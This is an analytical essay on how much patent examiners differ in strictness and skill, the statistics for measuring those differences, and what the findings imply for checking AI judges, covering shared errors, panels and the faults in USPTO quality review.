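Cockburn and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, so they couldn't calculate grant rates. They measured an examiner's "generosity" by how often later patents cited the examiner's patents, reasoning that generous examiners allow claims that attract more citations. The court upheld 48 percent of the 182 patents. A patent whose examiner was one standard deviation more generous than average was about 14 percentage points less likely to be upheld. The disputed patent's own citation count made no difference, except for the part that could be predicted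 from the examiner's record. They found no effect of the examiner's experience or workload.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few patents, and the data are compatible with anything from about 4 to 25 points. Frequent citation may also reflect an important technology, and examiners in some art units handled nearly every application in a particular class. But if technology were the real explanation, the estimate should have shrunk when Cockburn and colleagues adjusted for technology, year and type of owner. Instead it rose from about 8 points to 14.

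Lemley and Sampat followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001 until the office granted them or the applicant gave up, so they could include applications that failed. Within the same art unit, examiners with at least eight years' experience granted 11 percentage points more applications than those with less than two. When experienced examiners granted a patent, they were 13 points more likely to have granted it without first rejecting anything. They also cited 1.7 fewer earlier patents than the newest examiners, who cited about 6.5.

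Studies that follow the same people over time find a different effect of experience, but an applicant in 2001 faced this gap whatever its cause. The examiner's identity also mattered beyond experience. Art units alone explained 18 percent of the variation in how many earlier patents the examiner cited, and adding individual examiners raised this to 53 percent, after a correction for the large number of examiners.

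### Examiners also shape what they grant

Two examiners may both grant an application and still produce different patents. A claim to a hose clamp with a hook covers more products than a claim to a hose clamp with a hook that comes undone when somebody tightens the clamp, because each added condition excludes some clamps. Feng and Jaravel found that the number of words per claim rises by 57 percent on average between filing and grant. Frakes and Wasserman describe a 2004 study by the legal scholar Doug Lichtman, who tracked changes to the text of about 2,200 applications that became patents. His results suggest that differences between examiners account for about two-thirds of the variation in how heavily they edit claims.

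Feng and Jaravel wanted to know what these habits do to patents after the grant. They used 1.27 million patents from 9,564 examiners, leaving out follow-up applications, which usually go back to the same examiner. Their model is roughly:

patent's outcome = average for the art unit and year + examiner's effect + chance

Chance can seriously distort comparisons of examiners on rare outcomes such as lawsuits. Companies other than patent assertion entities (firms that buy patents to license or sue over them and make no products) take about 0.65 percent of patents to court, so an examiner with 100 patents might have zero or three lawsuits purely by luck. To correct for this, Feng and Jaravel calculated how far each examiner's patents were above or below the art unit's average in one year and checked whether the difference persisted in the next. Luck in one year doesn't predict luck in the next,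 so the covariance between the two years isolates the lasting differences between examiners. For lawsuits and for purchases by patent assertion entities, the uncorrected spread was more than four times too large.

The corrected differences between examiners are still large. Patents issued by an examiner one standard deviation above average on lawsuits end up in court about 64 percent more often, at a rate of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.65 percent. For other outcomes, one standard deviation corresponds to 63 percent more purchases by patent assertion entities, 24 percent more citations and about $3.3 million in the estimated value of a patent to a publicly traded owner.

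Feng and Jaravel argue that these effects come mostly from how examiners write patents, because adjusting for the examiner's grant rate hardly changes the effects. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the adjustment removes differences in leniency but not in skill. Two examiners can both grant 55 percent of applications but choose different ones. Feng and Jaravel also adjusted for the number of claims and for the patenting history of the inventor and owner, which helps, but these are only rough guides to merit.

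The evidence on particular habits is mixed too. Across all fields, patents from examiners who make applicants add more words face fewer lawsuits, even after adjusting for grant rates. Among information technology patents, that link disappears after adjusting for both grant rates and the examiner's other habits, and a high grant rate becomes the best predictor of lawsuits. The data clearly show that the examiner affects what happens to a patent, but how the examiner does so is less clear.

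### The objection that assignment isn't random

Examiners specialise more than the early studies assumed. In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2018) tested whether applications are assigned to examiners at random, using data on 2.7 million applications, 12,338 examiners and 590 art units. One test compares how a subclass, or narrow technology, is spread across an art unit's examiners with how the unit's work as a whole is spread. It sums *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the examiners, where *p* is an examiner's share of the subclass and *q* is the same examiner's share of all the unit's work. The sum is zero when the shares match.

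Suppose two examiners split an art unit's work equally, but one gets 65 of the 100 applications in a subclass. The total is 0.65 × ln(1.3) + 0.35 × ln(0.7), or about 0.046. Multiplying this by twice the number of applications gives a test statistic of 9.1, and random assignment would produce a value at least that high less than 1 percent of the time.

Righi and Simcoe found that applications in the same subclass were concentrated among particular examiners far more than chance would produce, especially in biotechnology, chemistry, mechanical engineering and semiconductors. The concentration was weaker in computer-related art units. Even within a subclass, applications with similar wording were more likely to go to the same examiner.

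Specialisation can make one examiner look more lenient than another. If one examiner gets battery electrodes, where 70 percent of applications deserve a patent, and another gets battery casings, where 50 percent do, their grant rates will differ by 20 percentage points even if neither makes a mistake. Important and broad applications were also unevenly spread across examiners. Specialisation explained most of this unevenness, and Righi and Simcoe saw no sign that supervisors steered such applications to particular examiners.

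Sowrirajan, Whalen and Uzzi (2024), in *High-Impact Innovations and Hidden Gender Disparities in Inventor-Evaluator Networks*, studied about 6.2 million applications and found that women examiners received women inventors' applications about 17 percent more often than random matching would produce. Women inventors also tended to get less experienced examiners. Some of this may again be specialisation, if women inventors and women examiners work in the same narrow fields. Either way, a simple comparison of examiners would be misleading.

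Feng and Jaravel replied to the objection by looking for art units where assignment clearly was close to random. They found 249, out of 710, where the last digits of serial numbers were concentrated among particular examiners in at least one year. In those art units the supervisor was evidently going by the number, which has nothing to do with the invention. They also repeated the analysis in information technology, where specialisation is weakest. The table shows how much one standard deviation between examiners changes each outcome, as a percentage of its average:

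| Outcome | All art units | Assignment by last digit | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value to the owner | 41% | 44% | 16% |
| Later citations | 24% | 21% | 23% |
| Purchase by a patent assertion entity | 63% | 40% | 41% |
| Lawsuit by another kind of owner | 64% | 56% | 64% |

The effects on citations and lawsuits barely depend on the choice of art units, but the effect on purchases by patent assertion entities falls by about a third, so specialisation may have inflated it. Feng and Jaravel attribute the low figure for value in information technology to a real difference between fields. They got similar results using a different source of chance variation, the number of cases each examiner had closed in the two weeks before an application arrived. Examiners who had closed more cases were more likely to receive the next application, whatever its subject.

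Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, provide a narrower defence. They studied whether patents on human genes discourage later research. The patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and separately compared genes whose applications happened to go to more lenient or stricter examiners. Both methods suggested that gene patents had no important effect on later research. If examiner specialisation had badly distorted the second comparison, the two methods would probably have given different results, though this is reassuring only for gene patents.

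These replies leave little doubt that examiners handling similar applications reach different results. They are weaker evidence about any one examiner, because a high grant rate may still reflect an easy specialty unless the art unit assigns applications by application number.

### A strict judge can also miss more

An examiner can be strict without being careful, rejecting more applications than a more skilled colleague and still granting more bad patents. Suppose that 60 of every 100 applications deserve a patent. A strict examiner with little skill might accept 36 of the good applications and 14 of the bad ones, for a grant rate of 50 percent. A more skilled examiner might accept 57 good ones and 8 bad ones, for a rate of 65 percent.

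The clearest evidence that this happens comes from medicine. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia and were assigned patients roughly at random. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia is like an examiner who finds a fault, so a high rate of diagnosis corresponds to strictness. The radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more cases, judging by later diagnoses of patients they had cleared. If radiologists differed only in strictness, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in the radiologists' decisions.

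The less able a radiologist is to tell X-rays apart, the more sense it makes to be strict and diagnose pneumonia when in doubt, because missing it is worse than treating someone who doesn't have it. Patent examiners mostly face the opposite pressure because granting is the default, so poor skill could make them lenient. An unskilled AI judge could be strict or lenient, depending on its instructions.

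Appeals are an incomplete measure of examiners' skill because applicants appeal only rejections. Sowrirajan and colleagues report that experienced examiners grant more patents and that the appeal board reverses their rejections less often. They take this as evidence that experienced examiners are more accurate. But an examiner of ordinary skill could also have a low reversal rate by granting nearly everything and rejecting only hopeless applications. Any patents granted by mistake would not appear in the appeal data.

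### The failure rate of marginal cases

Even when researchers can't measure skill, they can sometimes work out how good the marginal cases are. Suppose two judges receive cases at random, and everybody later learns which accepted cases failed.

| Per 100 cases | Judge A | Judge B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Accepted, then failed | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Failures as a share of acceptances | 5% | 10% | 25% |

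Judge B's failure rate of 10 percent sounds tolerable. But B accepts 20 more cases than A in every 100, and 5 of those fail, so the marginal cases fail 25 percent of the time. In general, if *a* is a judge's acceptance rate and *f* is the failure rate among the cases that judge accepts:

failure rate of marginal cases = (*a*<sub>B</sub> × *f*<sub>B</sub> − *a*<sub>A</sub> × *f*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (*a*<sub>B</sub> − *a*<sub>A</sub>)

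This rate matters more than B's average for deciding whether to become stricter. Moving every case from B to A would avoid 5 failures but lose 15 good cases, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than three times as much harm as a false rejection.

In Lemley and Sampat's study, experienced examiners had a grant rate 12 to 17 percentage points higher than new examiners on applications that the European Patent Office had rejected. The two groups hardly differed on applications that the European office had accepted. The extra grants therefore seem to have gone to weaker-than-average applications, if the European office is a fair guide.

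The calculation depends on two main assumptions, one of which is that cases are assigned at random. If B's pile contained weaker work, so that A would have accepted 4 bad cases from it instead of 3, only 4 of the extra 20 cases would be bad and the true rate would be 20 percent.

The other assumption is that B accepts everything A accepts. Suppose instead that B rejects 10 cases A accepts and accepts 30 that A rejects. The totals in the table don't change, but the failure rate among the 30 cases only B accepts could be anywhere from 17 to 27 percent, depending on how many of A's 3 failures B rejects. Replacing A with B would still add 20 acceptances and 5 failures overall, but those differences would no longer describe a particular group of cases.

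Differences in skill break this second assumption, sometimes visibly. If A accepts 60 cases of which 6 fail, and B accepts 80 of which only 4 fail, the formula gives a failure rate of minus 10 percent for the 20 extra cases. A failure rate can't be negative, so with enough cases this result would prove that B isn't just a more lenient version of A. The radiologists produced this pattern. With many judges, researchers can use a weaker assumption called average monotonicity, which allows individual reversals as long as each case is, on balance, more likely to pass with more lenient judges. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test it.

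Patents cause two further problems, because examiners require changes to the patents they grant and because most bad patents are never discovered. If B demands fewer changes to the claims, some of the 60 patents that both judges would grant may fail only in B's version. If 2 of the 5 extra failures arise this way, the marginal cases fail 15 percent of the time, not 25. Owners also sue more often over patents granted by lenient examiners, so courts have more chances to find faults in those patents. A raw count of invalidated patents would then make lenient examiners look worse than they are.

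The calculation also needs many cases. With 1,000 per judge, the 25 percent in the example has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 100 per judge, the plausible range runs from below zero to nearly 60 percent. The median examiner's 119 applications are far too few, so patent researchers have to pool data from many examiners.

### How much AI judges differ

Researchers who study AI judges can avoid the dispute about assignment by giving every judge the same work. If judges A and B both review the same 1,000 outputs, a 20-point difference in their acceptance rates can't come from the outputs. Researchers can also check whether B accepts everything A accepts by counting the outputs that A accepts and B rejects. Patent researchers usually have to assume this about examiners.

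AI judges can differ in severity for trivial reasons. Suppose two judges rank a set of outputs in exactly the same order, but one scores every output a point higher on a ten-point scale. If the pass mark is 7 and the harsher judge gives 15 percent of the outputs a 6, the milder judge will accept 15 percentage points more. The two are equally skilled, and a developer could remove the gap by moving one judge's pass mark. If two judges accept the same share of outputs but pass different ones, they differ in skill or in standards.

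A judge's prompt and rubric (the list of criteria it applies) can change how strict it is as much as the choice of model might. A fair test would try every combination. Two models, two prompts and two rubrics make eight judges, which would need to give 4,000 verdicts to cover 500 outputs. If a demanding prompt lowered one model's acceptance rate by 12 percentage points and the other's by 3, it would be meaningless to call either model strict without naming the prompt.

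Published figures comparing the severity of current models, prompts and rubrics on the same work are hard to find. More research measures how well AI judges agree with people. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting human verdicts in 42 tasks, including whether an examiner would grant a patent. Some predictors used written criteria, which a language model or a program applied to each text, while others were trained directly on the texts and verdicts. Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of what the best predictors could capture in law, the field that includes patents, and 61 to 85 percent in peer review, fiction and humour.

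These numbers suggest that even a very good rubric omits part of what human judges respond to. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a model put on written criteria, the more of the unwritten part it lost. But the figures measure agreement and not strictness, so an AI judge could rank patent applications much as examiners do and still accept twice as many.

Patent grants are also an awkward training target for an AI judge. The same application might succeed with one examiner and fail with another, and its text wouldn't indicate which examiner reviewed it. A model trained on these verdicts would presumably learn something like the examiners' average leniency, along with any mistakes most of them share.

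It is therefore well established that human judges of technical work differ in severity, and very plausible that AI judges do too, but the size of the difference between AI judges has to be measured for each set of tasks and can't be taken from patent data. For superhuman outputs, comparing judges also doesn't give the marginal failure rate, because nobody may find out which accepted outputs were wrong. A developer would still learn where the judges disagree, and could have the available human reviewers check those outputs first.

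### One judge for everything

If a developer uses a single model, prompt and rubric to judge all of its outputs, the verdict no longer depends on which judge happens to get the case, which makes the judging fairer. If judges A and B from the table each took half of the cases, the verdict would depend on the assignment in 20 of every 100 cases.

The errors remain, however. If B judged everything, 8 bad cases in every 100 would get through, compared with 5.5 when the two judges split the work, and the errors would be much harder to notice. In an art unit where nine examiners grant about 60 percent of applications and a tenth grants 90 percent, the tenth stands out after a hundred cases or so, and a supervisor can ask why. If a developer gives all the work to a judge like the tenth examiner, the records show only that 90 percent of outputs passed, and the natural conclusion is that the outputs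 are good.

Every method described so far needs judges who differ. Feng and Jaravel could measure examiners' influence on lawsuits only because some examiners' patents ended up in court more often than their colleagues'. The marginal-case calculation needs two acceptance rates. A single judge's bias is the same in every case, so the verdicts alone can't show whether a pattern comes from the judge or from the work.

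Running the same judge several times won't show how verdicts vary between judges, because every copy has the same biases. Repeated runs can only identify close calls, where the verdict changes from one run to the next.

A developer can restore variation between judges by randomly sending some of the work to a judge built on a different model, with a different prompt. If it diverts 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, it can estimate the difference between the two judges' acceptance rates to within about 3 percentage points, enough to detect a large difference in leniency. To find out which judge is right, the developer still needs evidence from later failures or a careful check of particular cases. If both judges overlook the same kind of flaw, their acceptance rates may be nearly identical.

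## The same work judged twice

We can tell whether two judges accept the same work, and not just the same share of it, only by giving them the same cases. This sometimes happens with patents, because companies apply to patent one invention in several countries, and because the US patent office has at times had a second person check an examiner's decisions.

If two judges apply the same standard to the same work and reach different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. This is true even when nobody can tell which one, so it also holds for superhuman outputs. If two judges disagree on 20 percent of cases, their error rates add up to at least 20 percent, so their average error rate is at least 10 percent.

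Agreement proves much less, because both judges may have made the same mistake. Suppose each judge errs in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases. If they have shared errors, meaning that they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, the figure is higher:

chance that both err = *e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *e* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, both judges are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 percent, of cases.

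| Correlation between errors | Both right | Judges disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but the pair that shares the most errors disagrees least and so looks most reliable. Someone who saw the judges disagree on 9 percent of cases, and assumed that their errors were independent, would estimate that each judge errs about 5 percent of the time and that both are wrong in about 0.2 percent of cases. Both are actually wrong in 5.5 percent of cases.

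### One invention at two patent offices

Lemley and Sampat's study of applications from January 2001 includes about 2,700 that the applicants also filed at the European Patent Office. By June 2008, the European office had granted 1,271 of these, and 869 had failed there. The American office had granted 525 of those 869, or 60 percent. Only 128 of the 1,271 granted in Europe had failed to get an American patent.

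The two offices reached different results on 653 of 2,140 inventions, or 31 percent. If they applied the same standard, their error rates would have to average at least 15 percent. But 80 percent of the disagreements were American grants that failed in Europe, which suggests that the American office was more lenient. If the offices had the same standard and the same error rates, the disagreements should have gone in each direction about equally often.

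Some of the outcomes in these figures weren't examiners' verdicts. The European failures appear to include applications that applicants withdrew, and the American failures include applications that applicants abandoned, perhaps because their company had closed.

It's also unclear which office was right. Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat European decisions as a "gold standard" because critics accuse the European office of laxity too. *More Rigorous Patent Examination In US Than Europe And Australia?* (Nightingale, 2016) reports on a law review study that found American examination more rigorous than European, contrary to the usual view.

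Other researchers use a European rejection as a sign that an American patent is weak. Frakes and Wasserman describe a study by the economists Zhen Lei and Brian Wright, who looked only at inventions with an American patent. The European office was more likely to reject an invention when the American examiner had found a larger share of the relevant prior art. Lei and Wright suggest that American examiners recognise weak applications and search harder for grounds to reject them, even if they end up granting the patents. The European examiners may also have rejected these applications partly because they could use what the Americans had found.

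### Separating standards from mistakes

When two patent offices disagree about an invention, one may have made a mistake, or they may have different standards. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate these explanations using 408,133 inventions. Applicants had filed each invention between 2000 and 2006 in at least two of the five largest patent offices (the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China). The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31 percent of them.

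The statistical model gives each invention a level of merit, which is the same everywhere, and each office a threshold. In simplified form, an office grants a patent if:

merit + random error ≥ the office's threshold

The model also adjusts for the number of claims, the filing route, whether the applicant is local and whether the applicant filed there first. In a 2019 version of the paper, the estimated thresholds, in standard deviations of the random error, are 0 for China (the reference point), 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for South Korea, 1.84 for Europe and 2.40 for Japan.

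The American office would grant a patent for an invention with a merit of 1.5 and otherwise average features about 73 percent of the time, the European office 37 percent and the Japanese office 18 percent. The invention is above the American threshold but below the Japanese one, so an American grant and a Japanese refusal would both be correct by each office's own standard, and the opposite decisions would both be mistakes.

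Nobody observes merit directly, so the model estimates it from the decisions and the overall pattern across inventions. Most of the inventions went to only two offices. When two offices disagree, a difference in standards can explain it if the stricter one refused the invention, but if the stricter one granted it and the more lenient one refused, one of them has probably made a mistake.

The table shows the percentage of each office's granted patents that another office refused, and the model's explanation as percentages of the same total.

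| Office | Refused elsewhere | This office has a lower standard | This office made a mistake | Another office made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| United States | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| South Korea | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Europe | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Japan | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Different standards explain about two-thirds of the conflicts. The figures for mistakes don't mean that Chinese examiners are more careful than Japanese ones, because the Chinese office granted 96 percent of the applications in the sample. Hardly any were below its threshold, so it had few chances to grant one by mistake.

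For the same reason, the low American figure doesn't conflict with Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examiners grant more bad applications when they have less time. If time pressure makes every American examiner more lenient, the model treats this as a lower American standard and doesn't count the extra patents as mistakes.

The estimated share of mistaken grants also depends on the model. In an early version, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster (2016) estimated that 2 to 6 percent of grants broke the office's own standard, compared with 0.2 to 9.5 percent in the later version.

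A bigger limitation is that the model assumes examiners in different offices make their random errors independently. If every office that examines an invention grants it, the model classifies the invention as deserving a patent, so it can find mistakes only where offices disagree. De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge that every examiner might wrongly grant the same application, or that they might all miss a particular piece of prior art. Offices also share information. Under one international filing route they all receive the same search report, and some offices speed up applications by relying on each other's work, which can spread a wrong decision from one country to the next.

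A developer could fit the same kind of model to a group of AI judges that all reviewed the same outputs. This would show which judges have higher thresholds and which outputs they disagree on more than those thresholds would predict. It would be easier than with patents because the developer can give every judge the same instructions. But the independence assumption is much less safe, because different AI models learn from overlapping data, and the method would count a flaw they all miss as merit.

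### The second pair of eyes

Around 2000, critics accused the American office of granting weak patents on ways of doing business, such as Amazon's well-known patent on ordering with one click. In March 2000 the office started a programme known as the "second pair of eyes", in which a reviewer checked every decision to allow a business method patent. Rejections did not get the same check. *Administrative Patent Levers*, a law review article from 2012, reports that the reviewer spent about an hour on each allowance and flagged any problems for the examiner to reconsider.

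Rejections soon became more common. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the office rejected 44 percent of business method applications in the first three months of 2000 and 64 percent in the last three. Patently-O (2005) published the office's own figures for the following years:

| Fiscal year | Allowed | Abandoned | Allowance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 433 | 529 | 45% |
| 2002 | 492 | 1,400 | 26% |
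| 2003 | 495 | 2,598 | 16% |
| 2004 | 283 | 2,289 | 11% |

The rate then recovered only partly, reaching 23.5 percent in 2010 according to the law firm Finnegan (2011).

The number of allowances rose slightly between 2001 and 2003, but the allowance rate fell because abandonments increased almost fivefold. Some of that increase may only reflect how new the field was, so the fall in the rate may overstate how many bad patents the second review stopped. Applications had surged after a court confirmed in 1998 that business methods could be patented. An examiner can allow a strong application quickly, but a weak one may go through several rejections before the applicant gives up, so the early figures for a growing field include too few abandonments.

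At about the same time, the office also gave examiners more training, revised their guidelines, required them to search a long list of databases and brought in industry specialists to advise them. The rejection rate was already rising before the review began, from 38 percent in 1999 to 44 percent in early 2000.

Even if the review caused the fall in the grant rate, that wouldn't show that decisions improved. A reviewer who can overturn only acceptances can't raise the grant rate, however skilled the reviewer is. Suppose an examiner accepts 54 of 60 good applications and 16 of 40 bad ones, for a grant rate of 70 percent. A skilled reviewer might overturn 10 of the bad acceptances and 4 of the good ones. A reviewer who overturned 14 acceptances at random would overturn about 3 bad ones and 11 good ones. Both reviewers would lower the grant rate to 56 percent.

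The office did have some evidence of quality. Its separate quality reviewers reopened none of the allowed business method applications they checked in fiscal year 2001, and only one in 2002. But both groups of reviewers worked for the same office and may have overlooked the same prior art, in which case the quality reviewers would have had no reason to reopen anything. An hour is also only about a twentieth of the time an examiner has, hardly enough to repeat the search. The office didn't publish the data that would settle this. De Rassenfosse and colleagues quote two legal scholars who considered the review subjective and "guided by no apparent standards".

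By 2005 the second review had become a meeting at which the examiner explained an allowance to a supervisor and a senior colleague. Patently-O suggested that this was one reason the office expected to allow more than 700 business method applications that year. If so, changing the format of the review greatly changed the number of patents, but again there is no evidence about whether the decisions were better.

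A developer who adds a second AI judge to check only what the first one accepts should expect the same fall in the acceptance rate. To find out whether this helps, the developer also has to examine the work the second judge rejected, ideally in cases where the right answer is known.

### Examining an application twice from the start

A better test would be parallel examination, in which an office picks applications at random and gives each one to two examiners who don't know about each other. Both would apply the same law, so different official standards couldn't explain a disagreement between them. The office would learn about inconsistent rejections as well as inconsistent grants, and the second examiner couldn't go along with the first.

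Examining 1,000 applications a second time, at 20 hours each, would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one examiner's work. That is a small amount of work for an office with nearly 9,000 examiners. If the two examiners disagreed on 20 percent of the applications, the office would know the true rate of disagreement to within about 2.5 percentage points.

A more common approach is to re-examine a chosen group of decisions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which researchers read 1,167 claims from 74 American patents on human genetic material and judged 38 percent of the claims problematic. The sample contained only granted patents from one contentious field.

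The American office has also reviewed allowed applications from large patent families, groups of patents that descend from the same original filing, to check whether examiners had missed "double patenting", an attempt to patent the same invention, or an obvious variation of it, more than once. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* reports that examiners may have missed it in nearly 22 percent of the cases.

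In about 60 percent of the applications with an identified omission, the applicant filed a terminal disclaimer, which typically stops the later patent from outlasting the earlier one. In about 30 percent, the applicant made an amendment. These responses suggest that many of the objections had merit, though applicants may also give in because it's cheaper than arguing. The study covered only acceptances, as the second pair of eyes review did, so it excluded any good applications that examiners had wrongly rejected.

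Parallel examination by AI judges requires little beyond the computation. The sample should include outputs that an earlier judge rejected, and neither judge should see the other's verdict or reasoning.

### Shared errors among AI models

To measure shared errors directly, researchers need tasks with known answers, and they need to allow for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If this actually happens on 91 percent of questions, the excess is 9 points out of a possible 18, which gives a correlation of 0.5, the same as in the earlier example.

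In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues use a more detailed measure of this kind that also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer. In one experiment, AI judges scored other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

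This matters most when an AI judge checks an answer by working out its own. Suppose the judge and the model that wrote the answer each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge will approve a wrong answer on at most 1 percent of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit rises to 5.5 percent. A developer who uses a closely related model as the judge may therefore lose much of the benefit of checking.

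The trend among more capable models is harder to interpret because, as models improve, a growing share of their remaining "mistakes" may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 2 percent of questions, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their errors will seem perfectly correlated. The models tested are also much weaker than current ones. The study is good evidence that AI models share errors and that this affects their judgments, but current judges need new measurements.

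Superhuman outputs have no answer key, so a developer has to measure the correlation on easier work and assume it's similar on harder work, though it could well be higher. Models that learned from the same textbooks may make different errors in a routine calculation but share a mistaken assumption about an unsolved problem.

### Repeated runs and panels

Running the same AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors the judge makes every time. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percent of bad outputs. If every bad output has a 10 percent chance of getting through on each run, a majority of three runs will accept only 2.8 percent of them. But if the same 10 percent get through every time, the majority will still accept 10 percent. A developer can tell which case is closer by checking how often the verdict on a bad output changes between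 runs. If it rarely changes, more runs are a waste of computation.

A panel of different models should help more, as long as the models have different blind spots. In the table, each of three judges wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones. The middle column assumes that half of the false acceptances come from a blind spot that all three judges share. All the other errors are independent.

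| An output passes if | False acceptances, no shared errors | False acceptances, half shared | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, working alone, accepts it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| All three accept it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

If acceptance has to be unanimous, the panel rejects more than a quarter of the good work. That might be worthwhile if it cut false acceptances to 0.1 percent, but the shared blind spot keeps them at 5 percent or more.

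Replacing one of the three judges with a model that doesn't share the blind spot hardly helps if the majority decides. The other two still outvote it when they are both wrong, and the panel accepts about 6 percent of bad outputs. If all three judges must accept an output, the same replacement cuts false acceptances to about 0.5 percent, because the new judge can reject bad outputs that the other two miss.

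Rejecting an output whenever a single judge objects still produces many false rejections. A developer can avoid many of them by first having a person or another judge check the specific flaw that the dissenting judge identified.

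## What internal quality review measures and misses

Few organisations have the resources to make every decision twice from scratch, so most check their judges by having a colleague read a sample of finished decisions. The American patent office does this on a large scale and publishes the results, but two government audits in 2025 found faults in the review process that probably make examiners' work look better than it is. Developers check AI judges in similar ways, so the same faults could affect those checks.

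### Three layers of review

GAO's 2025 audit describes three layers:

| Review | Who does it | How much they check | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | The examiner's own supervisor | At least eight office actions a year per examiner, about 6% | The examiner's performance rating |
| Random review | The Office of Patent Quality Assurance, a separate unit | About 12,000 office actions a year, about 1% | Published compliance rates |
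| Data integrity review | Managers of that unit | Finished random reviews that the unit's director selects | Consistency among the reviewers |

In a random review, the reviewer marks an office action as noncompliant if the examiner got even one claim wrong under any of the four legal tests, either by missing a rejection or by making an unjustified one. Because the compliance rate mixes false acceptances with false rejections and covers rejected applications as well as granted ones, it doesn't measure what share of granted patents are valid.

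In its reply, printed with GAO's audit, the office points out that the random reviews are done by people who work outside the examiners' departments and have no targets for finding faults. The sample is also large enough that chance should move the overall compliance rate by less than a percentage point. But a large sample doesn't help if the reviewers miss errors, or if managers correct only some of the reviewers' mistakes.

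### An error rate that divides by the wrong number

The supervisory reviews have a more basic problem, because supervisors don't have to choose office actions at random. One examiner told GAO about a supervisor who let examiners pick which actions to submit, so the examiner took particular care over those. Officials said that supervisors can use a tool to select actions at random, and that some departments expect them to.

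A supervisor who finds a clear error can leave it out of the examiner's rating and offer coaching instead. Officials who had done these reviews said they usually counted an error only if the examiner had made the same kind of error repeatedly. This makes the ratings a poor record of how often examiners make errors, though it may well be good management. An office action with five errors also counts the same as one with a single error.

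The office then calculates the error rate for examiners at grade GS-12 and above as follows:

error rate = reviews that found a clear error ÷ all office actions the examiner issued

The error rate is the number of errors divided by all the office actions an examiner issued, when it should be divided by only those the supervisor reviewed. An average examiner issues about 140 actions a year. If the supervisor reviews eight and finds an error in every one, the error rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7 percent. The limit for a "fully successful" rating is 6.49 percent, so the examiner passes. It would take ten actions with errors to exceed the limit, and fewer than a fifth of examiners had ten or more reviews in a year.

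This formula also rewards output. An examiner who issued 200 actions and failed all eight reviews would have an error rate of 4 percent.

Dividing by the number of reviews would remove the distortion, but eight reviews are too few to measure one examiner's work. If an examiner fails two of eight randomly chosen reviews, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3 to 65 percent. The office could learn much more by combining reviews across many examiners, if supervisors chose the actions at random and recorded every error.

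About 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings in fiscal year 2023. Official guidance describes the higher rating as "rare, high-quality performance". In 2022, the office had made both ratings easier to earn by raising the permitted error rates.

The office replied that its guidelines tell supervisors to review more office actions when they find an error, and that the quality rating also considers good practice. It also said that more than 500 examiners had faced action over unacceptable quality since fiscal year 2021, and that more than 400 of them had left. The system therefore catches some poor work, but that doesn't make the error rate a sound measure of other examiners' work.

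### Corrections in one direction

Reviewers make mistakes too, so managers in the quality assurance unit sometimes reopen a finished random review. GAO found that managers changed the outcomes of 41 reviews between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, excluding technical corrections. In 39 of these, they changed the finding from noncompliant to compliant, which raised the published compliance rate.

Officials said that managers could withdraw a concern but generally couldn't add one after sharing the review with the examiner's department. Departments also had little reason to report an error that a reviewer had missed, because doing so would lower their own scores. The formal record contained no reason for 30 of the 41 changes.

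Correcting mistakes in only one direction can make a figure less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 office actions and mark 840 compliant and 160 noncompliant. If 42 of the 840 are actually noncompliant and 16 of the 160 are actually compliant, the true compliance rate is 81.4 percent (840 − 42 + 16 = 814), and the reported rate is 84 percent. If managers correct only the 16 actions wrongly marked noncompliant, the reported rate rises to 85.6 percent, which is further from the true rate.

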